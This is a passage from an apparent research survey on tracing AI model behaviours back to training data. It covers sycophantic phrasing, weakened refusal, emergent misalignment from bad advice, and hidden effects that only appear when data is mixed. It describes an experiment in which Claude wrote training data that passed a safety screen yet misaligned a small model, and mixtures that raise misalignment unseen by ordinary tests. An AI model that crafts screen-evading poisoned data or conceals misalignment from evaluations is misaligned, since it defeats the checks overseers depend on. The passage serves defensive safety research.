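One reason that removing the top-ranked examples may not change a behaviour is that the dataset may contain more examples of it than the model needs to learn it. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 examples of a habit, and any 50 of them would teach it. A perfect ranking would put all 1,000 at the top, but if a developer removed 900, the model would still learn the habit from the remaining 100.

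That can't fully explain "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the training documents, roughly 50, contained wording of that kind, and the researchers removed 2,500 documents. They also deleted all the markup for bold type from the training data, and the model used bold just as often.

The behaviours may instead have come from unrelated data. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on programming problems, it still learned to present both sides and lean liberal. They suspect that the model had already acquired these habits in midtraining, as part of an assistant character that almost any examples of an assistant at work would bring out. Midtraining had included Tulu 3, an earlier set of assistant conversations. When they started from a version of the model without midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better, but still less well than they had expected.

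Refusal didn't increase when the model trained only on code, so it seems to be something the fine-tuning examples taught directly. This would explain why attribution has had its clearest successes on real data with refusal. Reddy and colleagues provide another one. They took Tulu 3 and removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, then trained three small models on the rest and tested them with adversarial prompts. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

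| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Without the 20% that a language model judged least safe | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| Without the 20% that the gradients picked out | 37% | 30% | 41% |

Reading the examples barely helped because few of them looked harmful. The examples selected using gradients more often contained code that had failed to run, or arithmetic worked through as a story. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach the model a habit of complying immediately, but they haven't tested this. Most of the attacks that worked before filtering still worked afterwards, so the removed fifth of the data was far from the only source of the weakness.

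Some harmful training examples affect a model's behaviour more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed that rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each comparison, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

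But even training on only the least influential 5% of examples produced misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Removing a few especially bad examples would not have fixed this model, because the rest would have been enough to misalign it.

Paulo and colleagues couldn't find out why some examples were more influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence score. The results of a dataset audit also depend partly on which model is used for scoring. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, while rankings from different models often correlated much less and sometimes negatively. Filtering one model's data with another model's ranking still helped, but usually less.

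### Harmful data that passes screening

If harmless-looking data can weaken refusal by accident, someone could also write such data on purpose. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026). They told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still misalign a small research model, and they let it test its data against the screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Passing a screen is therefore weak evidence that data is safe if whoever wrote the data could test it against the same screen many times.

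Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that an example's effect can depend on the harmless data around it. They told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the other test prompts.

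Extra training doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Training only on Michael's lists, with 20 times as many of them, produced German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Suppose the model treats the tendency to use German as a sum:

German = a × (the task is a number list) + b × (the user is Michael)

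In Michael's lists, both conditions are always true, so the data only requires a + b to be large. Training on these lists alone tends to put the weight on a, the task. An ordinary question from Michael isn't a number list, so the model answers it in English. Other users' number lists aren't in German, so adding them pushes a toward zero. Training then has to put the weight on b, the user, and the model speaks German to Michael whatever he asks.

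The same thing happened with misalignment. The training examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks, each with a system prompt that openly asked for this. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about the same as before training. When four fifths of the examples were instead the original model's harmless answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt didn't change, so an ordinary safety test using that prompt would have missed the increase.

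Which data is the source of the German, or of the misalignment? Removing either part prevents it, so both are, just as dangerous knowledge and lost refusal can both be sources of the same answer. An auditor who tested only Michael's lists would pass them, and one who tested only the others would have no reason to object. To find the problem, the auditor would have to train a model on the mixture and test it with the right name. (The effect isn't universal. A Gemma model learned to answer in German from Michael's lists alone when it had 100,000 of them.)

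### What attribution can claim about pretraining

All the successes above come from fine-tuning or preference training, where a researcher can remove some examples and retrain in hours or days. Pretraining takes far more computing, and outsiders rarely have its data.

Checking the documents' scores is now harder than computing them, because it requires pretraining at least one more model. At the speed Reddy and colleagues reached, scoring the roughly 410 million web documents in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 18 days on the same eight GPUs, assuming similar document lengths. Without checking the scores, a researcher can't tell whether the ranked list is closer to Xiao and Aranguri's result or to Rosser and Lee's.

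The influence formula assumes that the parameters minimise the loss on the data in question, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have moved a finished assistant's parameters away from that minimum, which is a reason to trust the scores less. Repetition on the web is another, because many thousands of documents could each be enough to teach a model how a villain talks.

Vetter and colleagues linked emergent misalignment to web documents about villains, but they didn't pretrain a model without such documents to see whether the same features would form. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and survive later training, but it does not identify which data produces them.

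Researchers can make stronger claims about whole categories of text than about a single web page, which they can usually say only resembles what the model learned. Filtering a subject out of pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did with dangerous biology, takes one extra training run per category instead of one per document. It also removes the redundant copies that make individual documents look unimportant. An attribution ranking could help researchers choose which category to remove.
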